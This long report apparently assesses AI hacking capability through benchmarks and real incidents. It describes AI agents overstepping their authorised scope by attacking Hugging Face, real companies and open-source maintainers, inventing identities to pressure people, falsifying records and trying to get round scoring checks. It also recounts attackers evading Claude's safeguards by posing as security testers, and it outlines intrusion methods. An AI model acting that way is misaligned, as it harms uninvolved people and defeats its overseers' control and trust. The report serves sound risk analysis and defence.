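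Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions it needs. In the trainee example, removing any one of the permissions breaks the path to administrator. No controlled trial of least privilege is comparable to the studies of login keys, so the evidence for it comes from intrusions like Capital One's and from Verizon's 83 percent figure. Cloud services can show which permissions an account has used, so an administrator can withdraw those unused for a set period, such as 90 days. But this can remove a permission that an account needs only once a year, perhaps to close the company's books, and that task will then fail.

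## Do tests of AI hacking predict attacks on defended organisations?

Tests provide the most careful evidence on whether an AI could still break into an organisation that has withdrawn unused permissions and given its administrators security keys. Researchers can run the same attack many times and record every step. By December 2026, the best models could take over a well-built simulated network without help. However, none of the main public tests has included people trying to remove the model from the network.

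### What the model gets and what counts as success

A capture-the-flag task gives the model a target, such as a small website, containing a hidden piece of text (the flag) that the model can read only by exploiting a weakness. A correct answer therefore proves that the attack worked. The model typically enters commands on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. Ordinary software around the model, called a scaffold, runs each command and returns the result, and the model decides what to try next.

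Testers stop an attempt when the model has used up its budget, which they usually count in tokens. These are the fragments of text that a language model reads or writes, not the login tokens that intruders steal. The UK's AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt when it compares models over time, and up to 50 million on its harder tasks. Its 96 tasks are divided into four levels of difficulty. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, people with a technical background but little security experience can typically solve the easiest tasks, while the hardest require ten or more years in the field.

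Each of these tasks tests a single skill. A cyber range tests whether the model can combine many skills to move from machine to machine across a simulated network until it reaches a goal. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for its older ranges and records how many steps the model completes as well as whether it finishes.

Scores also depend on how testers count repeated attempts. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 83 percent of the time. The 83 percent figure is relevant when nobody notices the attacker's failures, but 30 percent is a better guide when defenders remove the attacker after one mistake.

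### AISI's results from April to December 2026

Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of AISI's expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives later AISI figures of 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview and 71.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The difference between the two models is smaller than the difference between Mythos Preview's own two scores, so it is weak evidence of which model is better.

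AISI's first range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. But the later version also finished "Cooling Tower", AISI's industrial range, in 3 of 10 attempts, where every other model had failed. The earlier version had got stuck there among the ordinary office computers, before it reached the industrial equipment.

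In a long attack, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of finishing. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a 96.3 percent chance of success at each step to finish 3 attempts in 10, and a 98.4 percent chance to finish 6 in 10. Real steps differ in difficulty, but this helps explain why a model can seem to go from failure to success in a few months.

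AISI also estimates the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens, the estimate was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of how quickly this length doubles fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which raised the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to almost six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, but AISI can't say by how much, because the two models solved nearly all of its longest tasks. Only six of those tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. The results are good evidence of fast progress but can't show how a model would handle an intrusion lasting weeks.

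### Zero Energy

AISI meant its newest range to be much harder. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a network with stronger security and no route planted for the model to find. AISI spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

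Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulation of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for the office, network management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software on the machines looks for attacks. The models started with a connection to the network but no login. AISI told them only their goal, which was to recover the stored password hash for the research section's main administrator account.

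GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while an infrastructure fault cut one short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Encrypted internal traffic did not keep either model out. AISI says the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them experimentally and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

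| Range | Route planted by AISI | Defences | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Yes, 32 steps | No active ones | Mythos Preview, later version: 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Yes | No active ones | Mythos Preview, later version: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No | Protective software on machines, but nobody responding | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

AISI had intended the models to break into the outward-facing machines first, but it misconfigured a router, which let them reach protected internal services directly. It had also turned off a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked any patches issued from September 2026 onwards. The result is therefore strong evidence about what these models can do once inside a network, but weaker evidence that they could get in from the internet.

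Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a different problem, which AISI reported in September. GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated maintainers of open-source software who were outside the scope of its task, without being asked to. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters even to an organisation with excellent defences, because an AI that chooses to attack suppliers may never have to face those defences.

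OpenAI says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket reports that in OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, or about one per 1,600 tasks, while Sol received 73. This finding and AISI's could both be true, because OpenAI simulated everyday coding work, whereas AISI ran a security test without the usual filters. AISI's setting is more relevant to predicting attacks.

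### AgentCyberRange and PACEbench

Two Chinese research groups have published tests in which some of the defences are switched on. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents on two kinds of task. In one, the agents had to find and exploit 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. In the other, they started from an exposed entry point and tried to take over as much of eight networks as they could. The networks contained 156 machines, 113 of them decoys. The agents had two hours, with a limit of 150 steps for the web tasks and 500 for the networks. A program checked whether each attack had worked, for example by testing whether the agent had read a random piece of text from a database.

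The best agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex program, solved 16.1 percent of the web tasks and 31.7 percent of the network tasks on average. With detailed hints about where the weaknesses were, it solved 33.0 and 46.3 percent. Agents failed on the web tasks mostly because they never reached the faulty page. GPT-5.5 found 35 percent of flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but 11 percent of those six away. On the networks, the agents wasted effort on machines with no useful weakness. In one case they took over a company's wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that would have opened the next system.

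Some of the eight networks had antivirus software, honeypots (fake services that raise an alarm when someone accesses them) or a second AI that reacted to suspicious activity. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, the agents could often alter it and get back in quickly. But they kept triggering honeypots, and their activity left warnings in the logs. The overall score combines networks with and without these defences, so it doesn't measure how much the defences helped. The agents' behaviour suggests that automatic blocking is a weaker obstacle than a person who reads the warnings.

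PACEbench has 32 environments, including three behind web application firewalls, which are filters that block requests resembling attacks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, gave each model up to five attempts at every challenge and counted the best one. The two highest-scoring models did as follows:

| Part of PACEbench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
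| --- | --- | --- |
| One vulnerable machine | 59% | 41% |
| Several machines, usually with sound ones among them | 37% | 37% |
| A chain of machines, each reached through the last | 13% | 7% |
| A flaw behind a firewall | 33% | 33% |

The PACEbench paper gives conflicting results for the last row. According to the text, no model got past any of the firewalls, but the results list one success in three challenges for both these models and for MiniMax-M2.1. The overall scores support the listed results. PACEbench weights its four parts at 20, 30, 30 and 20 percent, which gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a total of about 0.336 with the firewall success and 0.269 without it. The published total is 0.335, so it includes the success. The text may describe an earlier round of tests. Either way, three challenges are too few to show how well such firewalls work.

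In both benchmarks, agents did much worse when they had to work out which machine to attack. Real networks contain many machines that are no use to an intruder, so a test in which every target has a planted flaw will overstate what a model can do. But PACEbench tested models from 2025, and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026. Zero Energy had no planted flaws, and the two Astra models still found a way through. Newer models seem to be losing this weakness, so relying on it would be unwise.

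### How much difference would defenders make?

AISI points out that its older ranges don't penalise a model for actions that would set off alarms. A model can scan every machine and try hundreds of passwords without being disconnected. In a defended organisation, either action could end the attack.

Suppose an attacker had a 5 percent chance of being noticed and removed at each of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones". A model that never made a technical mistake would then finish only about 19 percent of its attempts (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). With a 1 percent chance per step it would finish 72 percent, and with 10 percent only 3 percent. In practice the risk varies by step, since a noisy scan is easier to notice than copying one file. Even so, the same model could be a serious danger or a modest one depending on how likely it is to be detected, which AISI's ranges don't measure.

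Even good detection protects society less than it protects a single organisation, because an attacker can try many targets. An attacker with a 19 percent chance of breaking into any one organisation would almost certainly get into at least one if they tried 20. At the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, the 20 attempts would cost about $3,400.

Speed matters too. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 15 hours, so a team that took 14 days to detect it, the median time Mandiant reports for intrusions, would be far too late. The comparison isn't exact, because human intruders often move slowly to stay hidden, and an AI that was easier to notice might be caught sooner.

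One useful result comes from AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which describes a two-week exercise in a staging copy of the institute's own cloud platform, with detection systems that matched those of the live one. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step attack that worked, using less than £150 of tokens. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

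A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of this activity, but a more advanced one correctly identified some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. AISI didn't test whether a security team would have acted on the alerts in time, which matters at least as much as whether the system raises them.

Real organisations also differ from the simulated ones in ways that would help an AI. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive, no forgotten equipment and no suppliers with standing access. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the range may be more secure than many live company networks. He also warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He thinks it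 possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. That seems fair, since many of those networks have no capable security team.

### Why the scores may be too low

A test measures what a model did with a particular budget and scaffold, so its score is a lower bound on what the model can do. On "The Last Ones", models were still making progress when they reached 100 million tokens. A run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, at the prices AISI gives. A ransomware gang hoping for a large payment could afford hundreds of these runs. AISI says that better scaffolds or a human steering the model could improve on the Zero Energy results.

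Hints also make a big difference. In AgentCyberRange, telling agents which pages had flaws raised one agent's success rate on the web tasks by almost 22 percentage points. A criminal wouldn't have the researchers' list of flawed pages, but might buy information about a target's network or have an expert suggest where to look.

The security firm XBOW tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the model's performance fell more without access to a running system than without the source code. Many weaknesses arise from settings or from how separate parts interact, so a model that can only read code will miss them. XBOW rated the model lower on tasks needing judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe. It also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results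 for less money, which a test that allows every model the same number of tokens would not show.

Safety precautions can also lower scores. AISI used to give some agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It paused its riskiest tests after agents used this access against real people, and resumed most work around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Zero Energy ran without internet access, whereas a real attacker could use public advice, new exploits and other people's tools.

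Even an accurate score goes out of date quickly. In April 2026, the best model finished an undefended range in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two models were solving a hardened range every time. Anyone predicting December's result from April's would have greatly overestimated the defences.

### Is Mythos overrated?

Sceptics have argued that the alarm about Mythos was exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched it on several tests and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. Epoch AI partly explains the matching results. Some testers used the earlier of two versions of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The April version, which Anthropic gave to its partners, was much stronger. Both models had also nearly reached the maximum score on several older tests, so those tests could no longer separate them. Mythos was clearly better on newer, harder tests.

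Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5.5 is about three months ahead of the earlier trend and Mythos about seven, though the confidence intervals overlap. It lacked a suitable test of flaw-finding that the best models hadn't already nearly mastered. It concludes that Mythos's abilities "aren't just 'hype'" and that wide access would force people to patch much faster.

This answers whether Mythos is better at building exploits, but only partly answers whether it would succeed against a defended organisation. Only one of the tests Epoch AI combined is explicitly about defence, and in it models write rules for detecting attacks. One of the largest, ExploitGym, runs with the usual protections against exploits switched off. ExploitBench leaves them on, but it tests a single browser component in isolation. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, has a benchmark closer to a full attack, on which Mythos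 Preview completed 29.2 percent of runs and its successor Mythos 5 completed 36.7 percent. Those scores are substantial, but they imply a much less reliable attacker than the exploit tests do.

The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is some evidence that a model able to finish "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts doesn't immediately cause visible mass attacks. The evidence is weak because the public version had safeguards, criminals need time to build tools around a new model, and victims often discover intrusions late or never.

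### What "Critical" means

OpenAI uses such results to assign a model a level under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, important real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

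On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but the flaws in that benchmark were public and might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra's score fell to 39 percent, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the blog of the Italian company noze. Some of the drop may come from harder flaws, but it is still a reason to distrust a perfect score on old ones. During the new test, Astra also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted, which is stronger evidence for the Critical rating than either percentage.

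Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed the other 140, so a Critical rating doesn't mean that a model can break into anything. The rating also doesn't measure how likely an attack is or whether defenders would notice one. Zero Energy fits the second definition fairly well, since the target was hardened and the models had only a goal, but the target was a simulation.

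The rating applies to the model's underlying ability rather than the version most customers use. OpenAI's published results come from a special level of access called Daybreak Blue. An ordinary user would face filters and monitoring. An attacker would have to get past these or avoid them by stealing the model.

Anthropic has relied less than OpenAI on a fixed cyber level. In the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it set formal thresholds for areas such as biological weapons, but for cyber operations it promised testing and said it might use tiered access. It used something like tiered access in April 2026, when it limited Mythos Preview to roughly 50 companies. This approach lets Anthropic make a decision before a model meets every part of a definition, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to than OpenAI's approach, which makes it easier to see which line a model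 has crossed. Both companies decide for themselves what their test results mean.

### When anyone can download the model

These restrictions work only while the developer controls access. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that make it work. Users can then remove the model's safeguards and run it where nobody monitors them, and the developer can't withdraw it.

AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the ranges, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the range comparison weaker because it relies on only a few ranges. AISI also thinks it may have slightly underestimated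 the open models, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

Open models were also cheaper. A full run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model made less progress on "The Last Ones", but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

The NCSC assumes that open models lag by four to six months and expects some comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027. Astra was released in early September 2026, so AISI's wider range would put them between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its estimate may not hold for jumps as unusually large as those that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those models appeared in April 2026, so the same range would put open equivalents between August and November. Testing the open models released that autumn would show whether the estimate held. If it did,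 organisations have only a few months before anyone can use abilities like Astra's without a developer's safeguards.

### A test against live defenders

AISI plans a new version of Zero Energy with stronger separation between its parts and two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. This will show how much the accidental head start mattered, but not what happens when a security team responds to the attack.

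The Bank of England's CBEST scheme is a suitable model. Hired specialists attack a bank's live systems without most of its security staff knowing about the exercise. To test AI, the organisers could recruit perhaps 30 organisations of different kinds and have both an AI and a human team attack each one at unannounced times, with staff responding as they normally would. The AI would start from the public internet with no login and a stated budget, and nobody would direct its steps.

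Organisers should record when the attacker gained a foothold, when the first alert appeared, when somebody acted on it and whether the attacker had reached its goal by then. The main result would be how often the AI reached its goal before the defenders removed it, compared with the human team. If the AI usually set off alerts and staff removed it in time, scores on undefended ranges would be a poor guide to the danger for organisations with such staff. If it usually reached its goal before anyone acted, the range scores would be a good guide, and organisations would need to isolate suspect machines automatically. Comparing organisations with and without round-the-clock monitoring would show how much the monitoring helped.

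Running an autonomous attacker on live systems would be risky, particularly when a model has attacked simulated outsiders without being asked. A sensible first trial would use a full copy of a company's network, with strict blocks on outside connections and the company's real security team on duty. Staff who know about the copy might be unusually alert, so the trial should last several weeks and include quiet periods. The trial would also miss attacks through real suppliers, which organisers couldn't authorise without the suppliers' consent.

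Testing an AI against 30 organisations would be enough to detect a large danger but not to rule out a small one. If the AI failed at all 30, its true success rate could still be almost 10 percent. A single bank might accept that risk, but at that rate an attacker with 1,000 similar targets could expect to get into nearly 100 of them.

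## What AI agents have done in real intrusions

AI agents have already attacked organisations with live defences, mostly by accident during tests of their hacking skills. In 2026, people targeted Siemens controllers using tools they had written with AI. In four other cases, between September 2025 and July 2026, agents carried out most of the attack themselves. The important questions about each case are who set the goal, what kind of weakness the agents used, whether they broke any encryption, how much people did, and who noticed the attack.

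### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as Chinese state-sponsored.

People set the goals and chose about 30 targets. They also decided when Claude should move from scouting to attacking, whether it could use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. Between these decisions, Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits and tried passwords. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

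Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours on a break-in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. The operators had more control than those times suggest, because they picked the victims and approved each attack. In the extortion campaign Anthropic stopped earlier in 2025, people directed much more of the work. The criminal there got in through compromised virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted connections into an organisation's network.

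The weaknesses were ordinary, and Anthropic reports no broken encryption. Claude exploited flaws in internet-facing servers, then collected credentials from configuration files and tried them on other systems. The group relied mostly on free, publicly available hacking tools, including password crackers, which guess passwords until one matches a stolen hash and don't break the hash function itself.

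Claude also made things up. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle may have been temporary, since OpenAI's agents checked stolen credentials themselves the following summer.

Critics objected that Anthropic published none of the traces that defenders normally use to check such a claim, such as network addresses or fingerprints of malicious files. The company also didn't name the victims or explain what pointed to China. Outsiders therefore can't confirm who was responsible or how much the AI did. Anthropic's best evidence of autonomy is that Claude received several requests a second for sustained periods, far faster than a person could type. That rate makes it very likely that software was running the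 operation, but it doesn't show how much of the work succeeded.

Anthropic noticed the campaign because it could see activity on its service. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims. It doesn't say whether any victims had already noticed the intrusions.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models build working exploits. OpenAI set the goal of solving the exercises. Without being told to, the agents chose to attack Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, because they inferred that the site might hold material about the test.

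Many of the agents had been given tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. Those tasks make up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

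Investigators disagree about what the agents wanted. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the solutions, according to a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The agents could already produce the right answers, but expected the scoring program to check whether they had obtained them honestly. If this explanation is right, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face to get around a check that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is probably the better one, because they had about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did.

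The agents reached the internet through a zero-day in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The next day, agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers by exploiting flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. There they found more credentials, which gave them access to cloud accounts, code repositories, the company's VPN and its internal chat. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level control in several groups of servers.

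SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for defenders, attributes most of this spread to exposed service credentials. It describes the speed and autonomy as new, but not the techniques. The timeline supports this, though finding and using so many different weaknesses in a few days would be impressive for a human team too.

Some security controls worked. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied the method for running code on a Hugging Face server and obtained that server's credentials, but its attempt to read secrets from the wider system failed because those credentials lacked permission. Hugging Face found that agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the tests, and had not altered any public models. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break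 things". The damage was therefore limited partly by what the agents were looking for, and an agent told to destroy data could have done far more with the same access.

No person directed the intrusion, but people at OpenAI had chances to prevent it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, they discovered agents had taken over Artifactory. They took it offline, fixed what they had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

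Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, helped by a language model it used to sort its security alerts. The recorded activity ends on 13 July, about two days after the agents first ran code on its servers. Those two days are much shorter than the 14-day median in Mandiant's investigations, but several times longer than the agents needed to gain administrator-level control. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish, but the company didn't know whose system it was. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. It linked the attack to its agents only on 20 July, after a separate alert about its own systems.

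Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. When its staff tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on the company's own machines, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days.

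### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations in six of those runs. The testing company Irregular had provided the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

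People set the goal in each test, which was to capture a flag from a fictional target. The models found the real victims largely by chance:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional name. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further in.
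- An unnamed research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, using credentials from an exposed diagnostic page and a well-known type of database attack.

The other weaknesses were equally basic, including weak passwords and services that didn't require a login. Claude broke no encryption, but websites' encryption certificates affected its reasoning in the Mythos 5 case. The model considered whether it was on the real internet, where publishing the package would be a real attack. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the companies that had signed the certificates, which were genuine.

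Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the target was real, but this didn't make it stop. The research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

No person intervened during the attacks, although the registry's security system automatically removed the package. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything, and a company that overlooks a weak password may well also overlook an intruder who uses it.

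### AISI's agents and the software maintainers

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 tests of seven models that AISI ran on two simulated networks in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the model makers' cyber filters. It set them the goal of solving the simulated network, but in 10 of the tests, agents chose outside targets themselves and took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

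In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. A member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no harm. The agent also sent people messages and files intended to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run its code.

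These agents mostly tried to exploit trust in people and software suppliers. They broke no encryption, and AISI has found no evidence that the attempts caused real-world harm. But it says several attempts failed only because people were vigilant, not because of any dependable technical barrier.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The difference between the models is less informative than it looks because many of the actions belonged to one continuing effort, in which later agents used accounts and instructions that one Mythos 5 agent had left behind.

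Some task prompts also wrongly suggested that the exercise had no permitted solution. As with ExploitGym, an apparently impossible task may have encouraged the agents to look elsewhere. But some agents did this even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

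### The weaknesses compared

The Hugging Face column below includes what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems.

| Weakness | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | AISI's tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software flaw | Yes; unclear whether new | Yes, including zero-days | Yes, of a basic kind | None reported |
| Known flaw left unpatched | Not stated | Yes, at OpenAI | None reported | None reported |
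| Misconfiguration | Credentials in configuration files | An outside application with no login | Open services and an exposed diagnostic page | None reported |
| Stolen, weak or exposed credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Supplier or shared software | None reported | Attempted | Yes, a malicious package | Attempted |
| Deceived people | None reported | None reported | None reported | Attempted |
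| Broken encryption | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Every case in which agents got in involved credentials. Legacy systems are missing from the table, but this is little evidence that they are safe, because most of these agents were solving software exercises and had no reason to look for older equipment such as water pumps.

Several episodes in the Hugging Face case could be mistaken for broken encryption. In late June, Artifactory accepted a forged login token with an invalid signature and issued a valid token in exchange. The signature method was sound, but Artifactory didn't enforce the result of the signature check. In July, agents stole signing keys and used them to make tokens that other systems accepted as genuine. Agents from another OpenAI model later found an encrypted signing key stored with the material needed to decrypt it.

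The agents also worked out the secret answers that ExploitGym generated for its tasks with a cryptographic function. Wijk and colleagues report that a real answer matched one the agents had calculated from a default starting value, which suggests that whoever set up the tests had never changed the default. All of these are the kinds of mistakes that programmers and administrators have been making for decades.

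### Which intrusions become public

The strongest evidence comes from the Hugging Face intrusion, because Hugging Face reported an AI attack before anyone knew that OpenAI was responsible. The two companies agree on the main events and confirmed the link by comparing stolen credentials. For GTG-1002 and the three breaches in Anthropic's tests, most of the public evidence comes from the company whose model was involved.

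The METR and Redwood investigation was more independent, but it had limits. OpenAI restricted it to events between 26 June and 13 July and could remove non-public information from the published text. The three investigators spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI to read the records, because there were far too many for them to read themselves. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

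The records weren't entirely reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications by the agents in about 7 percent of the records they evaluated, whereas OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for investigators to be able to run the models, read complete records and interview staff. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* reports that Irregular has promised its own white paper.

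Unreported cases are a bigger problem. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events but couldn't tell which model had attacked it. The model could be identified only from OpenAI's records. If a criminal had used an open-weight model on rented machines, no AI company would have had such records, and the attack might never have been traced. If the attack had also been less conspicuous, the victim might never have noticed it. The public cases therefore overrepresent agents that acted conspicuously on systems where an AI company or a public institute kept full logs.

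There may also be many more cases with human operators. Malpedia's catalogue page *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists 37 group labels for Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. But a label only means that Anthropic was tracking a group, which may have been committing fraud or spreading propaganda rather than breaking into networks.

Because many of the agents were running without their usual safeguards, these incidents can't show how often customers' agents would do the same. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents were over a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This finding is encouraging about accidental attacks, though OpenAI was testing its own product. It is less relevant to deliberate attacks, because the GTG-1002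 operators got past Claude's safeguards for a while by pretending to be security testers.

### What the pattern supports

The breaches in Anthropic's tests fit the ordinary-security view well. Better passwords, login checks and hidden diagnostic pages would have blocked most of what Claude did. The maintainer who refused the code at AISI's expense and the Hugging Face system that denied an agent's request also applied ordinary controls.

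Hugging Face's experience is harder to reconcile with that view. The company couldn't have patched flaws it didn't know about, and its monitoring caught the agents within days, but they still gained administrator-level control in half a day. Ivezic would probably reply, reasonably, that tighter permissions and shorter-lived credentials would have slowed the agents down. But Hugging Face is a technology company that already uses AI to sort its alerts, and few organisations are better prepared.

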